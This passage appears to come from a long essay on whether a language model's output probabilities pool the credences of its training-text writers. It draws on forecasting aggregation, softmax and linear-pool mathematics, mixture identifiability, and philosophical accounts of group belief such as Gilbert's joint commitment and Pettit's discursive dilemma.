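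The second way is selection, which works even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 50% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces the text is right with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 on both subjects. Each expert is right only 70% of the time across the two. The pool can beat both experts at a temperature of 1 because its weights change with the question. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models reached almost perfect accuracy this way even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

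Chess models have improved since, but not in ways that test the theory much further. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a model that won 163 of 200 games against the 2024 model trained on players rated up to 1500, drew 30 and lost 7. A large gap is unsurprising because the older model had seen only weaker players. The paper also reports a more relevant result from training copies of the new model further on the games of 14 leading players, past and present. The copies stayed within 40 rating points of the original model, which was rated about 1886, far below the players themselves. Concentrating the weight on an excellent player does not make a model excellent if the network cannot reproduce that player's moves.

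### Shared errors and copied text

Suppose 30 writers independently find the right date for an event, while one website gets it wrong and 39 others copy it. The right date has a text share of 30/70, or 0.43. At a temperature of 0.5 its probability falls to 0.36, and it approaches 0 as the temperature does. Lowering the temperature reduces accuracy here because the 40 websites count as separate pieces of evidence even though they all repeat one mistake.

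Krestnikov used the small models trained on correct and incorrect mathematical solutions to measure how much it matters whether errors agree. With four random errors for every correct solution, simple copying would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but the model gave it 36%. Consistent errors had no such disadvantage. When a single false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of the pairs tested, and this rose to 90% when the rule produced 80% of the solutions. A consistent false rule differs somewhat from copied text, since the model can apply it to new problems, but both let wrong answers accumulate.

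Statisticians describe this problem by asking how many independent experts a group is worth. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that m experts whose opinions depend on each other are worth k independent ones, where k is at most m. In a simple case, where all the experts' errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them reduces the error as much as averaging

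n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a million experts are worth barely two.

Errors are even more correlated in crowds of language models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a simulated market of ten was no more accurate than a single copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the answers had probably leaked into the training text. The paper suggests that the models share errors partly because they learned from much of the same text. If so, combining models from different companies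 adds fewer new opinions than it might seem to.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that they have a common source of error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that two unconnected models may both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, and that how excessive their agreement looks depends on how one accounts for difficulty. But shared errors don't cancel, whatever their cause. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that as voters are added, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the share on which each is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the first share is 10%, the failure rate settles at no less than 10%.

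Averaging and extremising can both produce inaccurate forecasts. Douven collected forecasts from 15 models and tested them on 94 questions whose answers became known only after the models' training ended. The plain average had a quadratic penalty of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. The median forecast did worse, at 0.343, and the equally weighted logarithmic pool, which tends to be more extreme than the plain average, did worse still. These forecasts were probably too extreme already, so moving their average further from 0.5 would have increased the penalty.

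A formula that learned from earlier questions how to combine the models' forecasts reduced the penalty to 0.241, only slightly better than always answering 0.5. The size of a model's weight depended more on how independent its errors were than on how accurate it was. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so the formula lowered its forecast when some models were confident, and it therefore was not a pool of opinions.

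Peng and colleagues had better results with larger sets of questions. They divided 70 model forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons, and in 11 of these they found a pair of weaker models that matched or beat the strongest when combined using weights learned from separate questions. Adding more models did not consistently help. The weights did not have to sum to 1, so the method could also rescale the forecasts, which a true linear pool cannot do.

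### Answers that no writer supplied

The third way a model can surpass its sources in Abreu and colleagues' study is by combining facts that different experts know. If one expert knows who taught a painter and another knows where that teacher was born, neither alone can say where the painter's teacher was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on text by such experts and on examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that no expert could answer, the model was right 34% of the time when it answered directly and more than 60% of the time when it wrote out the intermediate step first. A method that guessed from how often names occurred was right 20% of the time.

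Writing out the step splits a question that nobody could answer into two questions, each of which somebody could answer. The model can still draw on a pool of writers for each step, but it may reach a conclusion that none of them reached. Evans made a similar exception for models that reason before answering, because their reasoning is more likely to determine the answer, though he noted that it does not always.

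A derivation can justify near certainty in an answer even if every writer was unsure of it beforehand. The averaging formula does not explain this confidence, because a weighted average of the writers' probabilities is never higher than the highest of them. Extremising the average can give a higher probability, but only on the assumption that the writers have independent evidence for the answer.

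Suppose mathematicians' credences that a conjecture is false range from 0.3 to 0.7. A model then constructs a counterexample that none of the mathematicians had supplied, and a computer proof checker accepts it. Every weighted average of the mathematicians' credences lies between 0.3 and 0.7, but the checked counterexample should make anyone who learns of it almost certain that the conjecture is false.

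## Is the pool inside the network linear, and can its members be identified?

An ideal base model's output probabilities are a linear pool of its writers' probabilities, but this result does not establish how the network computes them. In the usual design, the network adds scores from its parts, which amounts to logarithmic rather than linear pooling. A single next-token distribution is also not enough to identify the pool's members, although the model's probabilities for long documents narrow the possibilities.

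### Adding scores multiplies probabilities

Softmax makes the probability of token k proportional to exp(xₖ), where xₖ is the token's score. In most language models, each layer adds something to a running list of numbers, and the last layer calculates the scores from the total. One can therefore think of each score as a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. If two parts contribute aₖ and bₖ, the probability is proportional to

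exp(aₖ + bₖ) = exp(aₖ) × exp(bₖ)

If each part's contributions went through softmax separately, they would give two distributions. The network's output is the product of those distributions, rescaled to sum to 1, which makes it a multiplicative pool. It is also an equally weighted logarithmic pool of the distributions with scores 2aₖ and 2bₖ, since halving those scores and adding them gives the original sum. Lee and colleagues point out that logarithmic pooling describes any network that adds up scores and ends in a softmax.

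Logarithmic and linear pools differ most when one part gives a token a very low probability. Suppose one part gives Sydney and Canberra 0.5 each, while another gives Sydney 0.0001 and Canberra 0.9999. With equal weights, the linear pool gives Sydney 0.25 and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.01. As the second part's probability for Sydney approaches zero, so does the logarithmic pool's, while the linear pool's stays at about 0.25. Softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, so no part can rule a token out completely. But a part that lowers one token's score by 10 divides that token's odds relative to every other token by about 22,000, whatever the other parts contribute.

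To pool linearly, a network has to average probabilities after the softmax step, and a few designs do this. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a second output to the usual one. It gives probabilities only to tokens that have already appeared in the text, and the final distribution is

P(y) = (1 − λ)P₁(y) + λP₂(y)

where P₁ is the usual output, P₂ is the copying output, and the network sets λ afresh for each token. The largest models they trained this way, with 1.7 billion parameters, matched the final loss of ordinary models after between half and four fifths as much training. This is a true linear pool, but its two members are a general predictor and a copying device, not two groups of writers.

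### Would the members want to join?

Lee and colleagues ask which kind of pool would benefit its members if the members were agents. They represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, and take its welfare from an outcome to be the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. An agent gains from joining a pool if its average welfare is higher when the pool's distribution generates the outcomes than when its own does. For member i, the gain is

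Δᵢ = Σ P(o) ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) ln Pᵢ(o)

where P is the pool and the sums run over all outcomes o.

With two outcomes, this simplifies to (x − xᵢ) ln(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)), where xᵢ is the member's probability for the first outcome and x is the pool's. A member above 0.5 gains only if the pool is higher, and a member below 0.5 gains only if the pool is lower. Both kinds of pool give a probability between those of their members, so if one member is at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the first loses and the second gains. If they are on opposite sides of 0.5, both lose.

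With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit everyone. In this invented example, two writers agree about Canberra but disagree about which other city is more likely to be the capital:

| Distribution | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Each writer's average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.36 (from own distribution) |
| Second writer | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.36 (from own distribution) |
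| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.32 |

In the logarithmic pool, each writer's low probability for the other's second choice pulls down the pooled probability of that choice, which leaves more for the city they both favour. But Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of agents cannot all gain from a logarithmic pool, whatever their weights.

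When the members of a linear pool differ, pooling always leaves at least one of them worse off, however many outcomes there are. The proof uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The weighted average of the members' gains equals their average entropy, minus the pool's entropy, minus an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. The pool's entropy is higher than the members' average entropy, and the divergences are never negative, so the average gain is negative.

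Lee and colleagues explain this result by noting that the linear pool is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member to decide and the others can lose badly. In the example, the first writer's average welfare is −0.36 when the lottery picks them and −0.53 when it picks the other writer, which averages to −0.45. In an ideal base model, one writer is in effect dictator for a whole document. The lottery is repeated at every token, but this gives the same distribution over documents as a single draw would, because the weights shift towards whoever was likely to have written the text so far.

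This account's weakness is that it uses one distribution to represent both what an agent expects and what it wants. A doctor who is 90% sure that a patient will die does not want the patient to die. Lee and colleagues borrow the idea from active inference, the theory that agents act to bring about what they predict. They justify the logarithm by noting that language models are trained to maximize log-probability.

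But training maximizes the average of ln P over text that the writers produce, which is Σ Pᵢ(o) ln P(o) for each writer. The welfare formula instead averages ln Pᵢ over outcomes that the pool produces. The training average is how accurate a writer expects the pool to be, and it reverses the ranking in the example, since both writers expect a score of −0.394 from the linear pool and −0.405 from the logarithmic one. The welfare formula also implies that both writers would do best if the pool were certain of Canberra, although neither is certain of it. So the theorems are not a reason to avoid linear pools of credences. They would matter if parts of a network had aims of their own, which the paper assumes for the sake of the model.

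### Can a softmax network imitate a linear pool?

For a single prompt, a softmax network can reproduce any linear pool that gives every token some probability, by setting each token's score to the logarithm of its pooled probability. The network's output can therefore match the average of the writers' probabilities even though the network adds scores internally.

The difficulty is that the same last layer has to serve every prompt. It calculates the score of token k as

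xₖ = h₁wₖ₁ + h₂wₖ₂ + … + h_d wₖ_d

where the d numbers h₁, …, h_d depend on the prompt and the d numbers wₖ₁, …, wₖ_d belong to the token. Suppose d is 1, and Canberra, Melbourne and Sydney have the numbers 1, 0 and −1. A prompt with h = 2 gives them probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and a prompt with h = −2 gives the same probabilities in reverse order. The equally weighted linear pool of these two distributions is 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44. No value of h can produce it, because Melbourne's score is always halfway between the other two and so can never be the lowest. (The logarithmic pool, with h = 0, gives each city a third.) A second number for each token would solve the problem by letting the network lower Melbourne's score separately.

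In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) stated the general limit in terms of a table with a row for every prompt, a column for every token, and the token's log-probability in each cell. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give every row. A softmax network can reproduce the table exactly only if this rank is at most about d. At the time, d was typically in the hundreds and vocabularies had up to about 100,000 tokens, and Yang and colleagues suspected that the rank for real language was much higher than d.

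They proposed averaging the outputs of several softmaxes. This is a linear pool and escapes the limit, which still applies to a logarithmic pool that averages the scores before a single softmax. On a standard test, their linear version of an existing model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 54.4, compared with 57.3 for the original, and used slightly fewer parameters.

More recent work suggests that the limit matters less than Yang and colleagues thought. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that even with d = 2 a network can give the most probable next token the right probability to any precision. They argue that the last layer does more harm during training. The corrections that training sends back from the scores to the rest of the network pass through this layer, which removed 95% to 99% of their size in the models they measured. In one experiment,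 they trained a model on texts that each repeated a single symbol. The model could in principle represent this pattern perfectly, but with very large vocabularies it failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with the actual frequencies in their training text. Izzo also looked for the closest match that a last layer with d = 2,560 could achieve on about 84,000 passages if the rest of the network were unrestricted. This match was much closer than any trained model's, so the rank limit explains little of the mismatch on these passages. It is not known whether this would hold for far more passages.

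The largest model fitted about a fifth of the passages almost perfectly. At least half of the worst-fitting tenth occurred no more than twice in the training text. These misfits are weak evidence against the averaging claim, because one or two occurrences are a poor guide to what writers in general would put next. Misfits among common passages are stronger evidence. Among passages that occurred at least 10,000 times, the model tended to do worse where the real continuations were more varied, with a correlation of 0.81. Among common passages with varied continuations, the model did better on the longer passages. The Pythia models are small by current standards, and larger ones may reproduce disagreement better.

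### Many sets of members fit one output

Suppose a model matches its writers perfectly and gives Canberra a probability of 0.6. This could be the equally weighted average of 0.9 and 0.3. It could also arise if writers who always name Canberra have 60% of the weight and writers who never do have 40%, or if every writer has a probability of 0.6. Knowing that the pool is linear rules out some possibilities. For instance, a member with half the weight must have a probability of at least 0.2, because otherwise the average could not reach 0.6 even if the other half always named Canberra.

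Logarithmic pools leave even more freedom. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zeros is the logarithmic pool of any number of different members, with almost any weights. All but one of the members can be chosen freely, and the last is then calculated so that the pool equals the distribution. With equal weights, members at 0.3 and 0.84 pool to about 0.6, and so do members at 0.01 and 0.996. Lee and colleagues therefore caution that the members in their theory need not correspond to any persona or circuit identifiable in a trained model.

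In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) approximated a model's scores after one prompt by a weighted sum of its scores after unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense, and generated coherent text from the result. A weighted sum of scores has the form of a logarithmic pool, except that some weights may be negative. This decomposition doesn't identify real members of a pool, because it is implausible that the answer to the first prompt is the pooled opinion of whoever might have written the nonsense.

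### What long documents add

A model also gives probabilities to whole documents, and these contain more information about the members. Suppose that each document has one writer, who names the capital in several sentences and chooses the city independently each time. Four different groups of writers would produce these probabilities:

| Writers' probabilities of naming Canberra | First sentence names Canberra | First two do | First three do |
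|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 80% of writers 0.75, the rest 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 60% of writers 1, the rest 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

One sentence cannot distinguish any of the groups, and two sentences cannot distinguish the second group from the third. Three sentences distinguish all four. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) prove the general rule in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*. If a mixture has m members, 2m − 1 independent draws from the same member are always enough to determine the members and their weights, while 2m − 2 are sometimes too few. The rule considers only mixtures with at most m members, so a group with three kinds of writer could still match all three figures for the second group.

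For a thousand kinds of writer, the rule requires 1,999 draws per document, but fewer can be enough if the writers' distributions are varied enough. Distributions are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, allowing negative weights. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) show in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* that if every k of the m members are linearly independent, (2m − 1)/(k − 1) draws are enough. With a thousand members and k = 101, that is 20. If all the members are linearly independent, three draws are enough, according to *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020). Linear independence can't reduce the number for a yes-or-no question, because at most two distributions over two answers can be linearly independent, but it might for a choice among thousands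 of words.

Real sentences are not independent draws, however. A writer unsure between the two cities may pick one and stick to it for consistency. If 100 writers each pick Canberra with probability 0.6 and never switch within a document, their documents look just like those of a group in which 60% are certain of Canberra and 40% reject it. More sentences about the capital would not help distinguish the two groups, although hedges or remarks on other subjects might.

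Even when the members can be identified mathematically, they are ways of writing rather than people. Two journalists who write the same way count as one member, and a novelist who also writes tax advice may count as two. Identifying the people whose credences went into the pool would require records of who wrote the training text and a way to infer what they believed from what they wrote.

### Looking inside the network

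The network's internal state may distinguish sources that its next-token probabilities do not. The internal state of Andreas's small model, for example, revealed the type of author. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested the idea on transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. They trained small ones on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. One process produces two random bits and then a third bit that shows whether the first two differ. The first bit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but a predictor has to remember it to get the third right.

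An ideal predictor of such a process keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every token. These probabilities play the same role as the weights wᵢ(x) on writers. Shai and colleagues could read them from the network's activations with a linear regression, although for this process they had to combine all the layers. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the ideal predictor's sets of probabilities (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences in the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network represented differences between sources that did not yet affect its output.

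This suggests that a network can store the weights of a linear pool even though its last layer adds scores. But Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states in advance and fitted their regression to them. A researcher studying a model of real text would first have to decide what the sources are. A regression might recover both weights on newspapers and weights on political outlooks from the same activations, but it would not show which were the members of the pool.

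## When does a group have a credence of its own?

Knowing every writer in a pool and each writer's weight would not settle whether the pooled credence belongs to them as a group. Philosophers disagree about what a group needs in order to believe something. In the weakest sense, a group's belief is just a summary of its members' beliefs, and the writers of a training text can have group beliefs of this kind. Most stronger accounts require members to know of each other, commit to a common view or act together, and the writers of a training text as a whole do none of these things.

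### What most members believe

The simplest account comes from the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held in 1975 that ascribing a mental state to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, call this a summative account, on which a group believes that p if and only if all or most of its members believe that p.

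The members need not know that the others exist, so the account applies to the writers of a training text as easily as to a committee. If 95% of the writers believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the writers as a group believe it.

The account is harder to extend to credences. Taken literally, it gives a group a credence of 0.6 only if most members have a credence of 0.6, and in the pool of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, only one member does. We could instead count anyone with a credence above 0.5 as a believer, but then most members can believe a claim even when the average credence in it is below 0.5. This can happen when a small majority leans slightly towards Canberra and everyone else firmly rejects it.

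In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List warns that people confuse several things when they talk about what a group thinks. An aggregate attitude summarises the members' attitudes. A common attitude is one that all the members hold and are aware of sharing. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right. An average of the writers' credences is an aggregate attitude, and calling it "what the writers think" does not make it common or corporate.

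Mohammad Shokri proposes that a group believes p only if a sufficient majority of its members believe p in the light of some considerations based on the group, and also believe that most of the others do. A teacher who writes about Canberra may well have views on what other Australians think, but probably has none on what the writers of a particular training text think.

### Which group would it be?

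Most writers have no opinion on most questions. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, shows why this makes averaging difficult. Suppose a question has three possible answers. One person gives them credences of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and another gives the first two 0.2 and 0.6 but has never considered the third. Averaging only the credences they have gives 0.15, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.15 instead of 1. Pettigrew thinks pooling should also take account of the credences that people's other credences commit them to. The second person is committed to 0.2 for the third answer, so the average becomes 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35.

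This works only if people's existing credences determine the missing ones. A medieval monk whose chronicle is in the training text has no credences that would determine one about the capital of Australia. A base model avoids the problem because a writer who would never produce a given prompt has practically no weight after it. But the pool then has different members for different prompts. The monk has far more weight after a sentence in medieval Latin than after a question about Australian politics, where he has practically none.

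In everyday talk, the group that a name refers to shifts in a similar way. The essay *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), prompted by Jennifer Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups*, contrasts two sentences about Russia. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was dishonest" is about the population. A sentence about what Russia expected from the peace talks at Brest-Litovsk may be about the Bolshevik government alone. Such shifts are harmless when summarising opinion, but they are a problem for the view that a single group holds all the credences in a model's pool, because nearly every prompt would pick out a different group.

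### Opinions and scattered knowledge

Pettigrew says that "the group's credence" could mean either a summary of the members' opinions or a summary of the knowledge spread among them. Jonathan and Josie are two historians who each hold half of a proof and doubt that the other half exists. Their group credence is low in the first sense and high in the second.

Pettigrew explains the second notion in terms of the first, as a summary of the members' credences after they have all learned each other's credences and updated. If the members started with the same prior credences, a 1976 theorem of Robert Aumann's implies that they will end up agreeing, so the choice of weights no longer matters.

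A base model averages what people wrote before any such exchange. Suppose Jonathan and Josie each publish a paper that describes one document and calls the theory unlikely. The training text then contains both halves of the proof and both verdicts. The model would probably repeat the verdicts if it answered immediately, but if it reasoned in writing first, it might put the halves together and come closer to the group's credence in the second sense.

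This conclusion probably would not be the historians' own. Dietrich treats a group as a virtual agent whose beliefs no real individual need hold, and requires that agent to be rational because the group's decisions depend on those beliefs. But Jonathan and Josie are not making a decision together. Dietrich also objects to identifying a group's beliefs with those of an outside planner who treats the members' credences as evidence, because a group's beliefs should not depend on an external observer. A model that reads both papers and draws a conclusion is in much the same position as that planner.

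### Compromise, consensus and joint commitment

Dietrich and List imagine three climate experts who give credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to global temperature rising by more than one degree within 20 years. The equally weighted average is 0.5. If the experts adopt it as a consensus, the group has a credence of 0.5 even on Quinton's account. If it is only a compromise for speaking or acting as a group, two of the three do not hold it, which raises the question of what makes it the group's credence.

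Margaret Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, rejected the summative view and proposed that group belief depends on joint acceptance. Gilbert and Pilchman illustrate the idea with a conversation about the weather. Joe, wanting to be pleasant, tells Karen that it is a lovely day, and she agrees for the same reason. When Fred comes along and grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her statement seems correct, whatever she and Joe privately think.

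On Gilbert's account, people collectively believe p if they are jointly committed to believing it as a body, which means roughly that they must together speak and act as a single believer would. The commitment begins when they all openly express their readiness to make it, and normally nobody can withdraw unless the others agree. The others have grounds to rebuke a member who contradicts the shared view when speaking as a member, although members may still say "personally, I doubt it." The climate experts could jointly commit to a credence of 0.5.

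A group like this can form very easily. In another of Gilbert and Pilchman's examples, six strangers sit in a train compartment, one says that it is too stuffy, and the rest murmur their agreement, which is enough to make them a group with a belief. But the passengers can hear each other, while someone who named Canberra in a school newsletter expressed no readiness to share a view with the other people whose writing would end up in the same training text. A writer who names Sydney may be wrong, but doesn't break any obligation to the other writers.

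Gilbert also allows members to authorise a leader, whose statements then commit them all, even those who don't know what the leader has said. If writers authorised a model to speak for them, they could therefore acquire a collective belief without any discussion. But they have not authorised one, and many of them died before language models existed.

Smaller groups among the writers may well have joint commitments. Andersen (2017) considers whether, and how far, whole scientific communities, as opposed to research teams, have collective beliefs in Gilbert's sense. A team's paper is a single document in the training text, so a team with its own belief can count as one writer in the averaging formula. But this does not imply that all the teams and individuals in the text together form another group with its own belief.

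Some philosophers, including K. Brad Wray, object that Gilbert describes acceptance, not belief. To accept a claim is to adopt it as a premise for some purpose, as a lawyer may do in court without believing it. Unlike belief, acceptance is commonly said to be voluntary, to aim at usefulness rather than truth, and not to come in degrees. If the objection is right, the climate experts have accepted the statement that the probability is 0.5, but the group still has no credence.

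Gilbert and Pilchman reply that only the agent who accepts a claim can will that acceptance. They argue that the passengers were not yet a group when they murmured agreement, so no group willed the belief and it was not acceptance. They also warn against assuming that every feature of individual belief carries over to groups. This reply may work for the passengers, but a panel that debates a number for a week and then votes to adopt it looks much more like a group that accepts something on purpose.

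### Lies, horses and grounds

Lackey objects that joint commitment makes it too easy for a group to choose its beliefs. Suppose everyone in an institution knows that p is true, but they jointly agree to accept that it is false, because admitting p would expose the institution to criminal charges. On Gilbert's account the institution now believes that p is false, so its public denials are sincere, although most people would call them lies.

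Lackey also thinks that a group's belief should not depend on how much time it had to decide. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* illustrates this with a horse race. Most members of a group think Cisco is most likely to win, then Jasper, then Whiskey. The rest put Whiskey first, Jasper second and Cisco last. With the race about to start, they all agree to say that Jasper will win, although Jasper is nobody's favourite and more discussion would have led them to Cisco. The essay defends Gilbert on this point, because individuals also form different beliefs when they have to hurry.

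Averaging credences can favour Jasper even when there is no hurry. Suppose 60% of the members give Cisco, Jasper and Whiskey credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other 40% give them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The linear pool gives Cisco 0.34, Jasper 0.40 and Whiskey 0.26. But if each member writes down only the winner they think most likely, Jasper's name never appears, and a model that matched these texts would give Jasper a probability of 0.

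On Lackey's account, a group believes p if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and the combined grounds for their beliefs do not seriously contradict each other. Operative members are those whose views count for the group, such as a company's directors. The writers of a training text include no operative members, because nobody has given any of them that role.

Even if every writer counted as operative, a next-token probability would not show whether their grounds were compatible. The essay describes scientists who all prefer one theory to its rival. Half think it is simpler but explains less, and that simplicity matters more. The other half think it is less simple but explains more, and that explanation matters more. Lackey would say this community does not believe the theory. A model trained on the scientists' verdicts would give the theory a probability near 1,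 just as it would if they all had the same reasons.

The essay questions whether grounds matter in this way. The community teaches the theory and funds research that makes sense only if the theory is true, and the natural explanation is that the community believes it. In another of the essay's examples, a tobacco company has eleven directors who all believe that smoking causes cancer. Six remember the science correctly, but five misremember which chemical is to blame, so their grounds contradict each other. If the board then publicly denies the danger, it is surely lying, but on Lackey's account it has no belief to lie about. This is a serious problem because Lackey designed the account partly to make sense of corporate lies.

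### The discursive dilemma

For Christian List and Philip Pettit, an agent is something that has representations of the world, has aims, and can act on both. Pettit's example is a simple robot that scans a table top for bottles lying on their side and sets them upright, whatever their size, shape or position. A group can be an agent in this sense if its members organise themselves to form representations and act on them. The difficulty is deriving the group's representations from those of its members.

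In *Groups with Minds of their Own*, Pettit describes a court of three judges. By law, a defendant is liable if and only if their negligence caused the harm and they had a duty of care towards the victim.

| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions are not. The defendant wins if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if it votes on the two conditions and applies the law to the results. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma.

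In another of Pettit's cases, a group can oppose all its members. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three are against the plan. But each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favour, so if the group decides by voting on the conditions, it will approve the plan.

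A group could avoid the dilemma by requiring unanimity or by not working out what its views imply, but it would then often fail to reach a decision. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't accept contradictions instead, because it has to justify its decisions by considerations it has endorsed. Even if the members usually vote for different reasons, the group will eventually face an issue that its earlier decisions already settle, and a fresh vote may contradict them. To stay consistent, the group must sometimes overrule a majority, either on the conclusion or on one of the premises. List and Pettit proved a related impossibility theorem in 2001. Pettit concludes that a group that reasons in this way has a mind of its own, because its view on an issue can differ from its members' views.

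Others accept that such groups exist but not that they have minds. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues that the interactions of individuals explain what these groups do, which makes group agency at most a useful fiction. In *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, Overgaard and Salice argue that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to access its content in a conscious judgement. On this view, if groups are not conscious, even a well-run court has no literal beliefs.

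### Consistent averages and inconsistent answers

Linear pooling of credences avoids the discursive dilemma without overruling anyone. Suppose three kinds of writer hold the views of judges A, B and C with complete certainty, and have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The pool gives 0.7 to causation, 0.7 to a duty of care and 0.4 to liability. These numbers are consistent. The probability that at least one condition holds is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1, and all three kinds of writer agree that at least one does. This holds in general because the rules of probability require certain sums to match, and averaging preserves sums.

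The dilemma arises again if a model gives only its most likely answer to each question. A model with these probabilities would contradict itself as the court did if it were asked about causation, duty and liability in three separate conversations at a temperature near 0. It would answer yes, yes and no.

Dietrich and List explain the difference in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*. When the questions have enough logical connections, the kind of axioms that allow only linear pools for probabilities allow only dictatorships for yes-or-no judgements. If yes is 1 and no is 0, a weighted average of the members' answers is usually a fraction, and only giving all the weight to one member guarantees a 0 or a 1. Rounding the fraction to the nearer answer, as a majority vote does, produces a yes or a no, but the answers to different questions may then contradict each other.

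Sampling at a temperature of 1 does not prevent inconsistency if each question is asked in a separate conversation. The model would answer the three questions independently, and its answers would be inconsistent about half the time. In a single conversation, however, an ideal text predictor would never contradict itself, because its answers amount to the views of one writer chosen at random.

At a temperature near 0, the verdict in a single conversation depends on the order of the questions. If causation comes first, the model answers yes, which rules out B and raises C's weight to 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57. It then answers yes to the duty of care and must answer yes to liability. If liability comes first, it answers no. Pettit's court could reach the same two verdicts, but when it reasons from its premises, A and B are still members and its judgement binds them. The predictor becomes consistent by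 ruling out A and B as the text's writer.

Choosing a higher threshold for belief doesn't remove the problem. In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, three members of a health committee treat a risk as absent only if they are more than 95% sure of its absence. Each member is 99% sure that smoking doesn't cause two of three diseases and 93% sure about the remaining one, which is different for each member. Their average for each disease is 97%, so the committee would conclude that each risk is absent. The essay leaves open that the committee's credence in the absence of all three risks could also exceed 95%. This is impossible with linear pooling, because no member can be more than 93% sure that all three are absent, so the committee would deny each risk without being able to say that smoking is safe.

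### A group credence without agreement

Perhaps the best argument for group credence comes from groups whose members never agreed on anything. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* describes a university that pays women less and promotes them less often, although few people there believe that women's work is worth less. The university's rules and practices, together with the people who apply them, produce behaviour that we would explain by such a belief in an individual. If beliefs are whatever plays this role, it seems reasonable to ascribe the belief to the university. Someone could argue similarly that writers, developers, a training procedure and a model together form a structure with a credence of 0.6 in Canberra.

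But the university sets its own salaries, whereas the writers do not answer the model's users. They only write, and their separate beliefs and habits already explain why 60% of their sentences name Canberra, so a group credence would explain nothing further. The argument is more plausible if the group includes the developers and the model, since that larger group does act. The writers are then little more than its sources, and most of what makes the group look like a believer comes from the model and the company that runs it.

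The writers also have no way to correct the pooled credence. A court can reverse a judgement, and encyclopedia editors and traders can change a shared result they think is wrong. A writer who changes their mind can publish again, but the old text may stay in the training data, and the developers decide when to train a new model.

Treating the writers as a single rational agent would not justify the linear pool either. Dietrich proves that, under two mild conditions, a group that updates correctly on whatever any of its members learn must use a weighted geometric rule that gives every member some weight. This rule is a slightly more general form of the logarithmic pool. Such a group is certain of anything that one member is certain of, and the rule gives no result if there is no possible world that all the members consider possible. The writers of a large training text include people who are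 certain that the Earth is flat and people who are certain that it is not, so on this approach they have no group credence at all.

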